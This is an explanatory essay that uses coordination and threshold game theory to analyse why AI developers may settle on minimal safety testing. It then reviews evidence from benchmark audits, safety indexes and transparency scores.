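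Full testing breaks down if its cost rises by more than 3. A change in cost alone would then restore it only if the cost fell more than 7 below its original level. Between those limits, either practice can last, and which one an industry follows depends on its history. Two industries with identical costs could therefore differ, one testing fully and the other minimally, with nothing in their present circumstances to explain why.

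In this model, the good practice can survive a temporary rise in costs for one developer, but not for two at once. If the cost rises for only one developer, it cuts back, but each of the other five still sees four others testing and gains 1 by continuing. The one that lapsed rejoins them once its costs return to normal. If the cost rises for two developers, both cut back, and the remaining four then stop too because each sees only three others testing.

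These results assume that developers consider only the current release when they choose how to respond. A developer that expected its lapse to end the whole practice might accept a loss of 1 to keep it going.

### When developers have different thresholds

The six developers are identical, so they all have the same tipping point, which is unlikely in practice. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) allows tipping points to vary from person to person. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she does, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to exceed the costs for her. Every developer in the table has a threshold of four.

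Developers might also differ in the additional private benefit they get from full testing. One sells to hospitals that insist on it and gains 8, which is more than the 7 it loses by testing alone, so its threshold is 0. Four others gain 6, 4, 2 and 0, so their thresholds are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The last developer finds testing unusually expensive and loses an extra 2, so its threshold is 5.

If all six developers start with minimal testing, the one with threshold 0 moves to full testing whatever the others do. The developer with threshold 1 then follows, then the one with threshold 2, and so on until all six test fully. But if the second developer's private benefit is 4 instead of 6, its threshold rises from 1 to 2, and the six thresholds become 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The first developer still tests fully, but the process stops there because every other developer needs to see at least two others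 doing so. The average threshold has risen only from 2.5 to about 2.7. Full testing by all six would still be stable if the industry reached it, since each developer would see five others testing fully and no threshold is higher than five.

Granovetter's example is a crowd of 100 people with thresholds from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and so on until everyone riots. If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, only the first person riots. Granovetter imagines newspapers reporting a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second. The crowds are nearly identical, so he warns against inferring what people want from what a group does. By the same reasoning, an industry with minimal testing may contain almost the same mix of attitudes as one with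 full testing.

At each step, the people who act are those whose thresholds are at or below the share of the group already acting. The process ends when no one new joins. Granovetter applied this rule to 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. When the standard deviation was below about 12.2, no more than about six people ended up rioting. Just above that, nearly all of them did, although the average was the same. The wider spread meant that enough people had low thresholds for their rioting to bring in the rest.

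Cascades can also end a practice. Suppose the thresholds are 0 to 5, all six developers test fully, and a new owner ends full testing at the developer whose threshold is 0. The developer with threshold 5 now sees only four others testing and stops. That leaves too few for the developer with threshold 4, and so on until no developer tests fully. If the new owner had instead ended full testing at the developer with threshold 5, the other five would have continued. The whole practice can therefore depend on the developer whose commitment seems to matter least because it would test whatever the others did.

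It is unclear how serious this fragility is. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in individual behaviour can make the group's behaviour less sensitive to such changes. The stalled example suggests why. If either developer with a threshold of 2 happened to test fully for one release, the other would see two developers testing and join, and the cascade would resume.

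There is some evidence that thresholds can predict behaviour. Granovetter reports a study by David Dozier of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier estimated thresholds from 18 of the villages and used them to predict the outcome in the other five. The threshold model did far better than standard methods when women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, but worse when they explained less. Granovetter adds that some of those characteristics could not have been measured in advance. Nobody has comparable data on AI developers, and there are so few of them that thresholds would be hard to estimate.

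The threshold model is of little use when most firms have thresholds of 0 or 100 percent, because hardly any of them then base their choice on what others do. This happens in a prisoner's dilemma that firms play only once.

### How strongly firms must respond

Real developers choose how many weeks to test, not just between full and minimal testing. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) uses choices of this sort to explain how an economy can get stuck at a low level of output that nobody wants. Each participant chooses how active to be, and whether the economy can get stuck depends on how that choice changes when everyone else becomes more active.

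Suppose a developer tests for two weeks if its rivals test for three or fewer, and adds two weeks for each week they test beyond three, up to a total of eight. If all developers respond this way, each is content to match the others at two, four or eight weeks. Two and eight are stable, but four is a tipping point. If a developer's rivals test for four and a half weeks, it wants to test for five, and once they all do, each wants to test for six and then eight. If its rivals test for three and a half weeks, it wants to test for three, and soon all are testing for two.

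Cooper and John show that several equilibria of this kind can exist only if there are strategic complements and, somewhere along the range, a firm responds at least one-for-one to a change by all the others. If each developer instead tests for two weeks plus half of whatever its rivals do, the only equilibrium is four weeks. If a cheaper method then leads each developer to test for one week more, whatever its rivals do, they all end up at six weeks, because each also responds to the others' increase. Cooper and John call this a multiplier effect. If the cheaper method disappears, they return to four weeks, so there is no hysteresis.

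Suppose six developers each choose between two options. A developer loses *c* if it is the only one to test fully, and each rival that also tests fully adds *a* to its gain from full testing. Both practices are stable when *c* is greater than 0 and less than 5*a*. In the table, *a* is 2 and *c* is 7, which is below the limit of 10. The temporary shock raised *c* to 11, so full testing collapsed.

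Cooper and John also show that if each firm benefits whenever the others do more, all firms prefer the equilibrium with the most activity. Even in that equilibrium, activity is usually too low. A developer that tests for eight weeks stops there because another week would not benefit it on balance, and it ignores how much that week would benefit its rivals. All the developers would gain if each tested a little longer, but none would choose to do so alone.

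### The same firms, release after release

Repetition turned the two-developer prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and it can do the same with six developers. Suppose the higher cost of testing is permanent. The game is then a six-player prisoner's dilemma. Full testing gives a developer 3*n* − 1 and minimal testing still gives 10 + *n*, so minimal testing is better for a developer whatever its rivals do. Yet each developer would get 14 if all six tested fully and only 10 if all six tested minimally.

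The trigger strategy from the two-developer game also applies here, but full testing now ends permanently if any of the six developers cuts back. The first developer to cut back gets 15 instead of 14 in that release, a gain of 1, and loses 4 in every later release. If the chance of another release is always *d*, the expected number of later releases is *d*/(1 − *d*). Testing fully is worthwhile when the expected later loss, 4*d*/(1 − *d*), is at least 1, which is true when *d* is at least 20 percent.

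Minimal testing by everyone also remains an equilibrium. Northwestern University's *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that two players who defect whatever has happened before are in equilibrium, and the same is true of six. A developer that tested fully among five such rivals would get −1 instead of 10 and would not change what they did next. The textbook section *Supergames* explains that the bad outcome also supports the good one, because players can always fall back on what they would do in a single round, which makes the threat to do so credible. Because both outcomes are equilibria, minimal testing can be self-fulfilling even though each release on its own is a prisoner's dilemma.

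Many other arrangements are possible. Five developers could test fully and tolerate a sixth that never does. The sixth would get 15 per release and the others 11, which is still better than 10. One of the five could gain 3 by cutting back once but would lose 1 in every later release, so the arrangement lasts if the chance of another release is at least 75 percent. In general, players who are patient enough can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure on its own. Game theorists call this the folk theorem because it circulated among them in the 1950s before anyone published it. In *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, Friedman (1971) proved a version that relies on credible threats. The result shows that restraint is possible, but it gives little basis for predicting which outcome will occur because it allows almost any of them.

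Restraint that depends on repetition is also more fragile than restraint in the original six-developer game. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* works backwards from a final round that everyone knows is coming. Defecting in that round has no later consequences, so everyone defects. Players who foresee this have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. With the payoffs in the table, restraint can survive a known last release, because a developer whose rivals test fully gets 18 from testing and 15 from cutting back, even if no release follows.

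Secrecy also matters more here than with the payoffs in the table, where a developer that secretly cuts back while the others test makes itself worse off. If rivals notice a cut one release late, the developer that made it gains the extra 1 twice before the punishment starts. The chance of another release must then be at least 45 percent, instead of 20, for the punishment to deter the cut.

### Entry, size and partial testing

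Schelling shows that the same two payoff lines can describe different games as the group grows or shrinks. The model has six developers. If two of them closed, each of the remaining four would have at most three rivals testing fully. That is too few to reach the tipping point, so each would do better with minimal testing whatever its rivals did. All four would still prefer 12 each from full testing to 10 each from minimal testing, so the coordination game would have become a prisoner's dilemma.

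This holds only if the number of careful firms matters, rather than their proportion. Schelling notes that shipowners sharing the cost of a lighthouse need a certain number of contributors, while in other cases, such as emergency equipment on ships, the proportion may matter more. Firms sharing evaluation costs also need a certain number of contributors, but a reputation based on the industry average depends on the proportion of careful firms.

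If the gain from full testing depends on the proportion of a developer's rivals that test fully, newcomers that don't can make full testing no longer worthwhile. Suppose the gain is 10 times that proportion, minus 7, which gives the same values as the table when there are six developers. Three start-ups then enter and never test fully. Each of the original six now has eight rivals, five of which test fully, so its gain falls from 3 to −0.75. With only two such start-ups, the gain would have stayed positive. If the gain depended instead on the number of rivals that test fully, the start-ups would not change it.

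Differences in size can make full testing easier to establish. Schelling treats a participant with twice the weight as a coalition of two. If two of the six developers merged, each half of the new firm would benefit from the other half's testing, so the firm would gain by testing fully once three outside developers did, instead of four. A firm as large as four of the original developers combined would test fully whatever the others did. Mergers may therefore make the good practice easier to reach, even though an industry that shrinks because firms close may lose it. This result rests on the optimistic assumption that a merged firm captures all the benefit its parts would have given each other as separate companies.

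An actor's influence need not be proportional to its size. In one of Granovetter's examples, 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot, and someone with a threshold of 50 percent has not. If she has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and she gives friends double weight, the weighted share is 52.5 percent, so she joins too. Similarly, a developer that watches one close competitor more than the rest could change its practice when that competitor does, even if the industry average hardly changes.

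An intermediate option can also remove the bad equilibrium. Suppose developers can test partially, and this benefits the other developers as much as full testing does. Let the payoff from partial testing be 11 + *n*, where *n* now counts every other developer that tests partially or fully. A developer surrounded by minimal testing then gets 11 from partial testing instead of 10, so it switches, and the rest do the same. Once all six test partially, each gets 16 but could get 18 from full testing, so they switch to full testing. Nobody tests partially in the end, but without the option they would have stayed at minimal testing. Schelling describes such a choice as "always a bridesmaid, never a bride". The example works only if partial testing reassures the public as much as full testing does, and is better for a developer than minimal testing even when nobody else tests.

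## Why the worse practice can prevail and last

In the six-developer model, full and minimal testing are both stable, so the payoffs alone do not explain why an industry would settle on the practice that every developer likes less. Developers may choose minimal testing because it is less risky for them when they don't know what the others will do. They may have inherited it from a time when it made more sense, or they may be wrong about what their rivals want.

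### The safer choice

In the two-developer stag hunt, a developer loses 1 by being the only one to cut testing short and 2 by being the only one to test fully. It therefore loses more by wrongly trusting the other developer to test fully than by wrongly expecting it to cut testing short.

The game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten used this comparison to define risk dominance in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). In *When and Why?*, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) give a short version for two players. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger. The product is 1 × 1 = 1 for full testing and 2 × 2 = 4 for shortened testing, so shortened testing is risk dominant even though both developers prefer full testing.

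A quicker way to find the risk-dominant equilibrium in a symmetric game is to ask which choice is better for a player if the other is equally likely to make either one. Here, testing fully is worth 2 on average and cutting testing short is worth 2.5, so cutting it short is risk-dominant. In the launch game based on the model by Choi and colleagues, neither equilibrium is risk-dominant, because a firm would lose 25 by deviating alone from either.

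Risk dominance identifies the safer equilibrium, but sensible players won't necessarily choose it. Harsanyi and Selten themselves gave priority to an equilibrium that is better for everyone, as Crawford (1991) notes in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Under their theory, both developers should test fully, because each can see that this is best for both and can expect the other to see it too.

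With six developers, the equivalent of even odds is for a developer to think that the number of rivals that test fully is equally likely to be anything from zero to five. The average is then 2.5 rivals, and the developer's average gain from full testing is −2, so it tests minimally. But it is not obvious why a developer would believe this, especially in an industry where every developer would gain if all of them tested fully.

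### Small private doubts about payoffs

One answer is that developers are slightly unsure what testing is worth. Suppose full testing gives every developer an extra benefit *x*, perhaps from faults that only long tests catch. When *n* rivals test fully, the gain from doing so too is then 2*n* − 7 + *x*. If *x* is below −3, a developer would not test fully even if all five rivals did. If *x* is above 7, it would test fully even if none did. If everyone knows *x* and it lies between these limits, as in the original model, where *x* is 0, both practices are equilibria.

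Now suppose that each developer has only its own estimate of *x*, with a small error, and no other reason to think one value more likely than another. A developer that estimates −3 would break even by testing if all five rivals also tested. But each rival has a 50% chance of having a lower estimate, and a rival with a lower estimate won't test. The developer can therefore expect at most 2.5 rivals to test, and would lose at least 5 on average by testing.

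A developer with an estimate slightly above −3 is in nearly the same position, so it doesn't test either. The others can work this out, so the range of estimates at which nobody tests grows, and the same argument applies at its new edge. A similar argument works downwards from 7, where a developer would test even if no rivals did, and can expect at least 2.5 of them to join it. The two ranges meet at 2, where a developer expects 2.5 rivals to test and breaks even, since 5 − 7 + 2 = 0.

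Economists call this a global game. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) shows that in games with two players and two options each, this reasoning leaves only the risk-dominant equilibrium as the errors shrink towards zero. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) extends the analysis to many players and explains where the belief about rivals comes from. A developer exactly at the cut-off can't tell where its estimate ranks among the six, so every number of rivals with higher estimates, from none to five, is equally likely.

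Developers can reach the same conclusion without following this chain of reasoning. Morris and Shin show that a player need only estimate the payoffs, assume that every possible number of other players acting is equally likely, and choose the best action on that assumption. In the original model *x* is 0, which is below 2, so all six developers test minimally. If everyone knew the value of *x*, full testing would be an equilibrium for any value between −3 and 2, and everyone would prefer it, but even tiny private doubts about the value rule it out.

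Public information can bring the second equilibrium back. Suppose a published study also estimates *x* and every developer has read it. Each developer now has some idea what its rivals think, whatever its own estimate. Morris and Shin give a condition under which a single equilibrium is certain. Let *σ* be the standard error of the private estimates and *τ* that of the public one, both measured as fractions of the range in which either practice is possible (10 in this model). The condition is:

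(*σ*² / *τ*⁴) × (*σ*² + *τ*²) / (*σ*² + 2*τ*²) ≤ 2π

Suppose the study estimates *x* to be 0 with a standard error of 1, so *τ* is 0.1. If the private estimates have a standard error of 0.2, the left side is about 2, below 2π (about 6.3), and there is only one equilibrium. If the private estimates also have a standard error of 1, the left side is about 67 and both practices are equilibria again.

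A discouraging study also makes developers less willing to test fully than its content alone would justify. In the case with a single equilibrium, developers test fully only if their best estimate of *x* is above about 4.3, instead of 2. Each developer gives the study only 4 percent of the weight in its own estimate, but knows that its rivals have read it too.

Developers may not be able to solve the problem by telling each other their estimates. Morris and Shin show that such talk cannot be fully truthful if each player gains from the other's effort regardless of what it does itself. This condition holds in the six-developer model, where each rival that tests adds 1 to the payoff of a developer that tests minimally, so a developer that does not intend to test would still like its rivals to think testing is worthwhile.

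Whether global games describe AI developers depends on how much information the developers share. Large developers read each other's system cards and hire each other's staff, so they may share enough information about the value of a standard evaluation for both practices to remain possible. They know less about how much a rival would lose by testing for another two weeks. Private doubts are therefore more likely to push developers towards the choice that is less risky for them on testing time than on disclosure.

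### Groups that depend on their weakest member

The best-known experiments on this problem found that large groups nearly always ended up with the worst outcome. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 people repeatedly chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking. In each round, a player earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents times the player's own effort.

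Each player earned $1.30 if everyone chose effort level 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose level 1. A player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. When everyone chose the same level, no player could earn more by switching alone, so each of the seven levels was an equilibrium.

In the experiment Crawford describes, players' first choices varied widely, but 72 percent reached the lowest effort level within ten rounds. The experimenters then made effort free, and 96 percent reached the highest level within five rounds. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 percent reached the lowest level within another five. A few rounds of success under easier conditions did not establish a lasting practice.

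Pairs did much better. When the same two people played together throughout, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, efforts showed no clear trend.

A calculation shows why group size matters so much. Suppose a player considers only efforts 7 and 1. Choosing 7 is better if the chance that everyone else chooses 7 is above one half. In a pair, the player must therefore be more than 50 percent confident that the other will choose 7. If the others choose independently, the player must be more than 87 percent confident in each of them in a group of six, and more than 95 percent in a group of 16.

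Devetag and Ortmann report that later experimenters repeated the result with groups of 6 to 14 players. But their survey also covers many experiments in which players coordinated well, typically in small groups, with fixed partners, or when players could talk to or observe each other. They conclude that failure to coordinate on the best outcome is probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it.

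One experiment in the survey is direct evidence against risk dominance as a general prediction. Rankin, Van Huyck and Battalio had people play 75 stag hunts, each with slightly different payoffs. By the last ten rounds, players chose the option needed for the best outcome about 90 percent of the time, even in games where the other option was risk dominant.

Gärtner, Östling and Tebbe (2023), in *Do we all coordinate in the long run?*, studied 78 fixed groups of four in Copenhagen, and only seven reached the best equilibrium. They found no effect from playing longer, as three of 38 groups succeeded over 10 rounds and four of 40 over 50 rounds. Changing the stakes made no difference either. An earlier experiment by Berninghaus and Ehrhart had suggested that time would help, because five of six groups succeeded over 90 rounds, compared with one of six over 10.

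*Maximum effort in the minimum-effort game* (Engelmann and Normann, 2010), also run in Copenhagen, found that groups of six often reached the best outcome. Engelmann and Normann attribute this partly to the players' nationality, because groups with a larger share of Danes did better. The payoffs may explain some of the difference between the two studies' results. Gärtner and colleagues deliberately made effort less rewarding, so that choosing 7 over 1 made sense only if a player was at least two-thirds confident, rather than half, that all the others would choose 7.

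Even a handful of developers may therefore be too many to sustain the better practice. The payoffs in these experiments fit AI best if one careless developer can spoil things for everyone, for instance by causing an accident that turns the public against the whole industry. In the six-developer model, by contrast, full testing survives if one developer defects.

*Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1991) reports a companion experiment that more closely matches cases where firms compare themselves with the typical developer. Payoffs depended on the median effort in groups of nine, and players did better if their own effort was close to it. Crawford reports that, with minor exceptions, every group settled on the equilibrium determined by its first median choice. These groups reached neither the worst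 outcome nor the best one.

### Slow escape from a bad practice

Random mistakes can also make a bad practice last longer than a good one. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) study players who mostly respond to what others did recently but sometimes deviate by mistake or as an experiment.

Suppose that at each release, every developer in the six-developer model chooses what would have been best against its rivals' last choices, but has a 5 percent chance of doing the opposite. If two developers cut back on testing by chance in the same release, full testing ends, as it did when costs rose for two developers. At the next release, those two return to full testing, but the other four cut back. The two then cut back again.

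Escaping minimal testing is much harder. Five developers must switch by chance in the same release, because if only four do, each sees just three others testing and switches back. At these odds, full testing breaks down after about 30 releases on average, while minimal testing lasts more than half a million. Over a long enough period, the industry therefore spends nearly all its time at minimal testing. Both papers find that in games with two players and two options, the risk-dominant equilibrium prevails in this sense as mistakes become rare.

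The long run may be too long to matter in practice. If the chance of a mistake is 0.5 percent instead of 5, two lapses coincide only about once in 2,700 releases. With a release every three months, that would take almost 700 years, so full testing would also outlast any real company.

These waiting times are unreliable because large developers do not change their testing at random. A rival's impressive new model could frighten several of them into cutting back in the same month, so simultaneous lapses are probably more common than they would be if developers made mistakes independently. A developer can also deliberately test fully, hoping that others will follow. But full testing is still easier to end than to establish, however the changes happen.

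### When expectations can overcome history

Firms that look ahead could in principle escape a worse practice faster. In *History versus Expectations* (1991), the economist Paul Krugman considers workers choosing between two industries, one of which pays more as more people join it. Moving between them is costly, so workers care about future wages as well as present ones. Krugman finds that expectations can decide the outcome if workers care enough about the future, can move quickly and gain enough from others joining the same industry. Otherwise the outcome depends on where the economy started.

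Testing can work in the same way if the choice is long-lasting. Suppose that full testing requires a permanent team, each developer has one chance to build it, and one developer gets that chance before each release. The first to switch loses 7 in the first release, then 5, 3 and 1 as others join, before gaining 1 and then 3 in every later release. If each release has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another, its expected total gain is about 3.7. The first developer therefore switches if it expects the others to follow but not if it expects to remain alone, and either expectation can prove correct.

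With only an 80 percent chance of another release, the first developer to switch would lose about 8.1 even if all the others followed, so the industry remains at minimal testing. But if developers switched two at a time, each of the first pair would lose 5 in the first release and 1 in the second, then gain 3 in every later release. At the same 80 percent chance, each would have an expected overall gain of 3.8.

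This argument applies better to a few large companies than to many small ones, because large companies can plan for years and a few decisions can change the industry. The argument fails if the companies think the next model or two will settle the race. A developer that can change its testing for each release also has no reason to start testing first, since it can wait until four others test and then join them without loss.

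An industry may also keep returning to a bad practice because of present conditions rather than its past. The economist Omar Al-Ubaydli points out that groups which repeatedly choose the inefficient outcome in a stag hunt may do so because their members are averse to risk, and so be "continually drawn" to that outcome rather than stuck there. If developers keep cutting testing short because their investors are impatient, one successful release with full testing will not change the practice for long.

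### When firms misjudge each other

Developers may also be wrong about what their rivals want, whereas in the explanations so far they were at most unsure what their rivals would do. In pluralistic ignorance, most people privately favour a change but think most others oppose it. They act as if they oppose it too, which seems to confirm everyone else's mistaken belief.

In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied an example in Saudi Arabia, where husbands typically have the final word on whether their wives work. They surveyed about 500 young married men in Riyadh. Some 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many others agreed. The men misjudged even people from their own social setting, such as neighbours.

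The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men how many in their group actually agreed. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the informed men, 32 percent signed their wives up, compared with 23 percent of the rest. A few months later, 16 percent of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives, and 6 percent had interviewed for one, compared with 1 percent. The difference in how many wives had such a job was small and could have been due to chance.

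The underestimation itself seems to be real. The University of Lausanne's *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a later survey of students in Riyadh that largely reproduced it, although the pattern was different for questions about how women's work affects the family.

Correcting beliefs worked in Riyadh partly because a man could act alone. He could sign his wife up even if no other husband did, and he risked only the disapproval of other men, most of whom did not object. In the six-developer model, a developer that tests alone still loses 7, even if it has learned that its rivals would prefer full testing. It needs to know what they will do, and their preferences are only weak evidence of that.

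Large AI developers are also less likely than the Saudi men to misjudge each other's general attitudes, because they employ people to study their competitors and their executives talk about safety in public. Mistakes about private conduct are more plausible. For example, a developer might rush its tests because it wrongly assumes that its rivals rush theirs. Pluralistic ignorance inside a company may be closer to the Saudi case, for example if most engineers would support a delay but each keeps quiet for fear of seeming obstructive. That is conjecture, but an anonymous staff survey could test it.

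### A bad name that newcomers inherit

Outsiders' beliefs can also keep a bad practice going. In *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (1996), the economist Jean Tirole explains that people who can't clearly observe a member's record judge that member partly by the group's past behavior. New members can therefore suffer for what their predecessors did long after they have left, and members with little hope of earning trust don't have much reason to behave well.

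Suppose a careful developer always gets through a release without a visible failure, while a careless one does so half the time. Customers pay extra only if they think a developer is more likely than not to be careful. In an industry where 80 percent of developers have been careful, customers who see one clean release from a newcomer put the chance that it is careful at 89 percent, so they pay extra right away. Where only 10 percent have been careful, the same clean release raises the chance to 18 percent. The newcomer needs four clean releases in a row before customers will pay extra, and it may run out of money or patience before then. If it stops being careful, it confirms the industry's bad reputation.

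In Tirole's model, the bad reputation persists because of what the group did in the past, not because the group could choose between two equilibria today. Even if every developer trusted its rivals to be careful from now on, customers would still remember the old failures. Tirole works out the conditions under which the group can rebuild its reputation.

The mechanism is weakest for the largest developers. Customers know OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and can judge each partly on its own record, so a careful firm among them can get credit for its care before the whole industry improves. The mechanism matters more for start-ups with no record, and for practices that even well-known firms keep private. A customer who can't tell which companies rush their tests may assume they all do, and a company that takes longer then gets no credit for it.

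## What the record of AI developers shows

If every large AI developer skips the same safety test, they may be following a self-fulfilling norm. They may also be avoiding the cost of the test, reacting to the same event, or copying a rival that seemed to know better. Developers' conduct rarely shows which explanation is right, though it makes some more plausible than others.

### What would count as evidence

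The economist Charles Manski named this difficulty the reflection problem in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (1993). Someone who doesn't understand mirrors and sees a man and his reflection move together can't tell which one causes the other to move. Manski separated three reasons why members of a group may behave alike. They may respond to what the others do, respond to what the others are like, or share the same traits and circumstances. Only responses to what others do can sustain a self-fulfilling norm.

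Suppose six developers all test for four weeks. An outsider can't tell from this whether they influence each other. Each may test for two weeks plus half of its rivals' average testing time, or each may have settled on four weeks regardless of its rivals. A change that affects all six doesn't settle the question either. If a cheaper method appears and all six move to six weeks, each may have wanted one extra week and then responded to the others, or each may have wanted two extra weeks for its own reasons.

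A change at a single developer is more informative. Suppose a new owner at one of the six wants an extra week of testing. If developers ignore each other, the other five stay at four weeks. If each changes its testing time by half as much as its rivals' average changes, the other five each add a little over a day, because one firm has little effect on the average. Few outsiders could detect that, and detecting it wouldn't prove that the norm is self-fulfilling, since developers that respond this weakly have only one stable practice.

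When several firms change a policy together and their incentives are otherwise the same, the shift suggests that one firm's move led the others to follow. Usually, though, other incentives have changed too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly assessment by a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gave up earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Once one had done so, the others may have seen less point in refusing. Defence work may also have become more attractive to each firm regardless of what the others did.

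A practice that persists after costs have fallen, as in the six-developer model, is better evidence of a self-fulfilling norm. The evidence is stronger still when a developer makes its own conduct depend on its rivals' conduct, particularly if it does so in writing before it knows what they will do. But even a firm in a prisoner's dilemma can safely promise to match its rivals if it expects them never to change their conduct.

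Simple imitation is harder to rule out. If a developer adopts its rivals' test because it takes their choice as a sign that the test is good, it should drop the test when it learns that the test is bad. But a developer that uses the test to get scores comparable with its rivals' should keep it until they are ready to switch too.

### Evaluation: the rise and fall of a yardstick

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that lets people compare models. SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source projects. The model doesn't see the tests used to grade its work, and some of those tests were unfair. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 of the problems, and in August 2024 it published a cleaned-up set of 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

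Developers came to report SWE-bench Verified scores as standard when they released leading models, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The benchmark tests coding ability rather than safety, but OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its safety framework, the published policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and how it responds when it finds them.

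By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were limiting progress. It had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned, such as a function with a particular name. Others checked for fixes that the description left out.

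That makes about 82 flawed problems out of 500. If the other 418 were sound, a model that solved only those would have scored about 84 percent, not far above the best models of the time.

Models could also pass some flawed problems because their training data included the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three other models for this, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce parts of some problems or their solutions. Given only a problem's identifier, Google's model reproduced one fix, including the line numbers. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score, asked other developers to stop too, and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

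OpenAI withdrew that recommendation about five months later, in July 2026, when its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a similar audit of the 731 public problems in SWE-bench Pro. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, marked 200 of them as broken, and a separate group of engineers marked 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent were broken. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Since only about 70 percent of the problems were sound by OpenAI's estimate, some of those passes must have come on broken ones, for instance where weak tests accept an incomplete fix.

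A benchmark could plausibly be a self-fulfilling norm, because a score means more when rivals report the same one, and a developer that switches alone loses the comparison. But OpenAI dropped the benchmark without waiting for its rivals once it knew about the flaws, as a firm would if it had used the benchmark only because it believed it was sound. OpenAI also lost little by dropping it then, because scores had nearly stopped rising and so did little to advertise a new model.

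The other developers' responses to the audit are better evidence than OpenAI's. A developer that accepted the audit but kept publishing the score because its rivals did would fit the self-fulfilling account well, while one that kept publishing because it thought the audit exaggerated the problems would not. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives a reason to keep using the benchmark that has nothing to do with rivals. Anyone who wants to compare a new model with an old one needs the old benchmark. Epoch, a research organisation that runs benchmarks on many companies' models, labels this one flawed but still describes its own runs on 484 of the problems.

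Outside experts find the same gaps across developers in evaluation beyond benchmarks. None of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute report had run a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment to test whether its flagship model makes people better at causing harm. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Only OpenAI disclosed how its outside testing related to internal use, and it acknowledged that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, finds that safety benchmarks and company policies have increased, but not enough to keep pace with the spread of AI.

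If no developer runs uplift trials, that may not reflect a norm, even though it looks like one. The trials are slow and expensive, and they may produce a result that the developer would rather not have, so each company might skip them whatever its rivals did. Developers also change their testing for reasons of their own. In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full assessments from three months to six. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains in its change log that the shorter interval had made teams prioritize frequent testing over good testing. This explanation is convenient for Anthropic but plausible, and it doesn't mention competitors.

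The self-fulfilling account therefore fits the choice of a common benchmark moderately well. The record on depth of testing is as consistent with high costs as with this account. The record provides the least evidence about testing time, because developers seldom publish how long they test, so outsiders can't check whether they changed it together.

### Disclosure: transparency scores and missing system cards

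Disclosure is easier to track because anyone can check what a company has published. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 questions about how they build a general-purpose model, how it works and how people use it.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
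| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* describes the first edition's top scores, 47 to 54, as nothing to crow about. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* gives the second edition's average as 58. The average has since fallen to 40, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) calls a significant decline.

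The 18-point fall does not necessarily mean that companies across the industry slipped back, because the researchers also revised the index's questions for the 2025 edition and assessed several companies for the first time. Two of the newcomers, Elon Musk's company xAI and the image generator Midjourney, scored 14 each. Without them the average would have been about 45.

How the researchers gathered information may also have affected individual scores. Seven companies wrote their own reports and the researchers prepared the other six, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*. A company writing its own report can include things that an outsider would miss.

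The spread of scores is more informative than the average. In the same edition, IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. If every company disclosed little because it expected the others to disclose little, IBM would have had no reason to publish so much. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it, not on industry-wide incentives.

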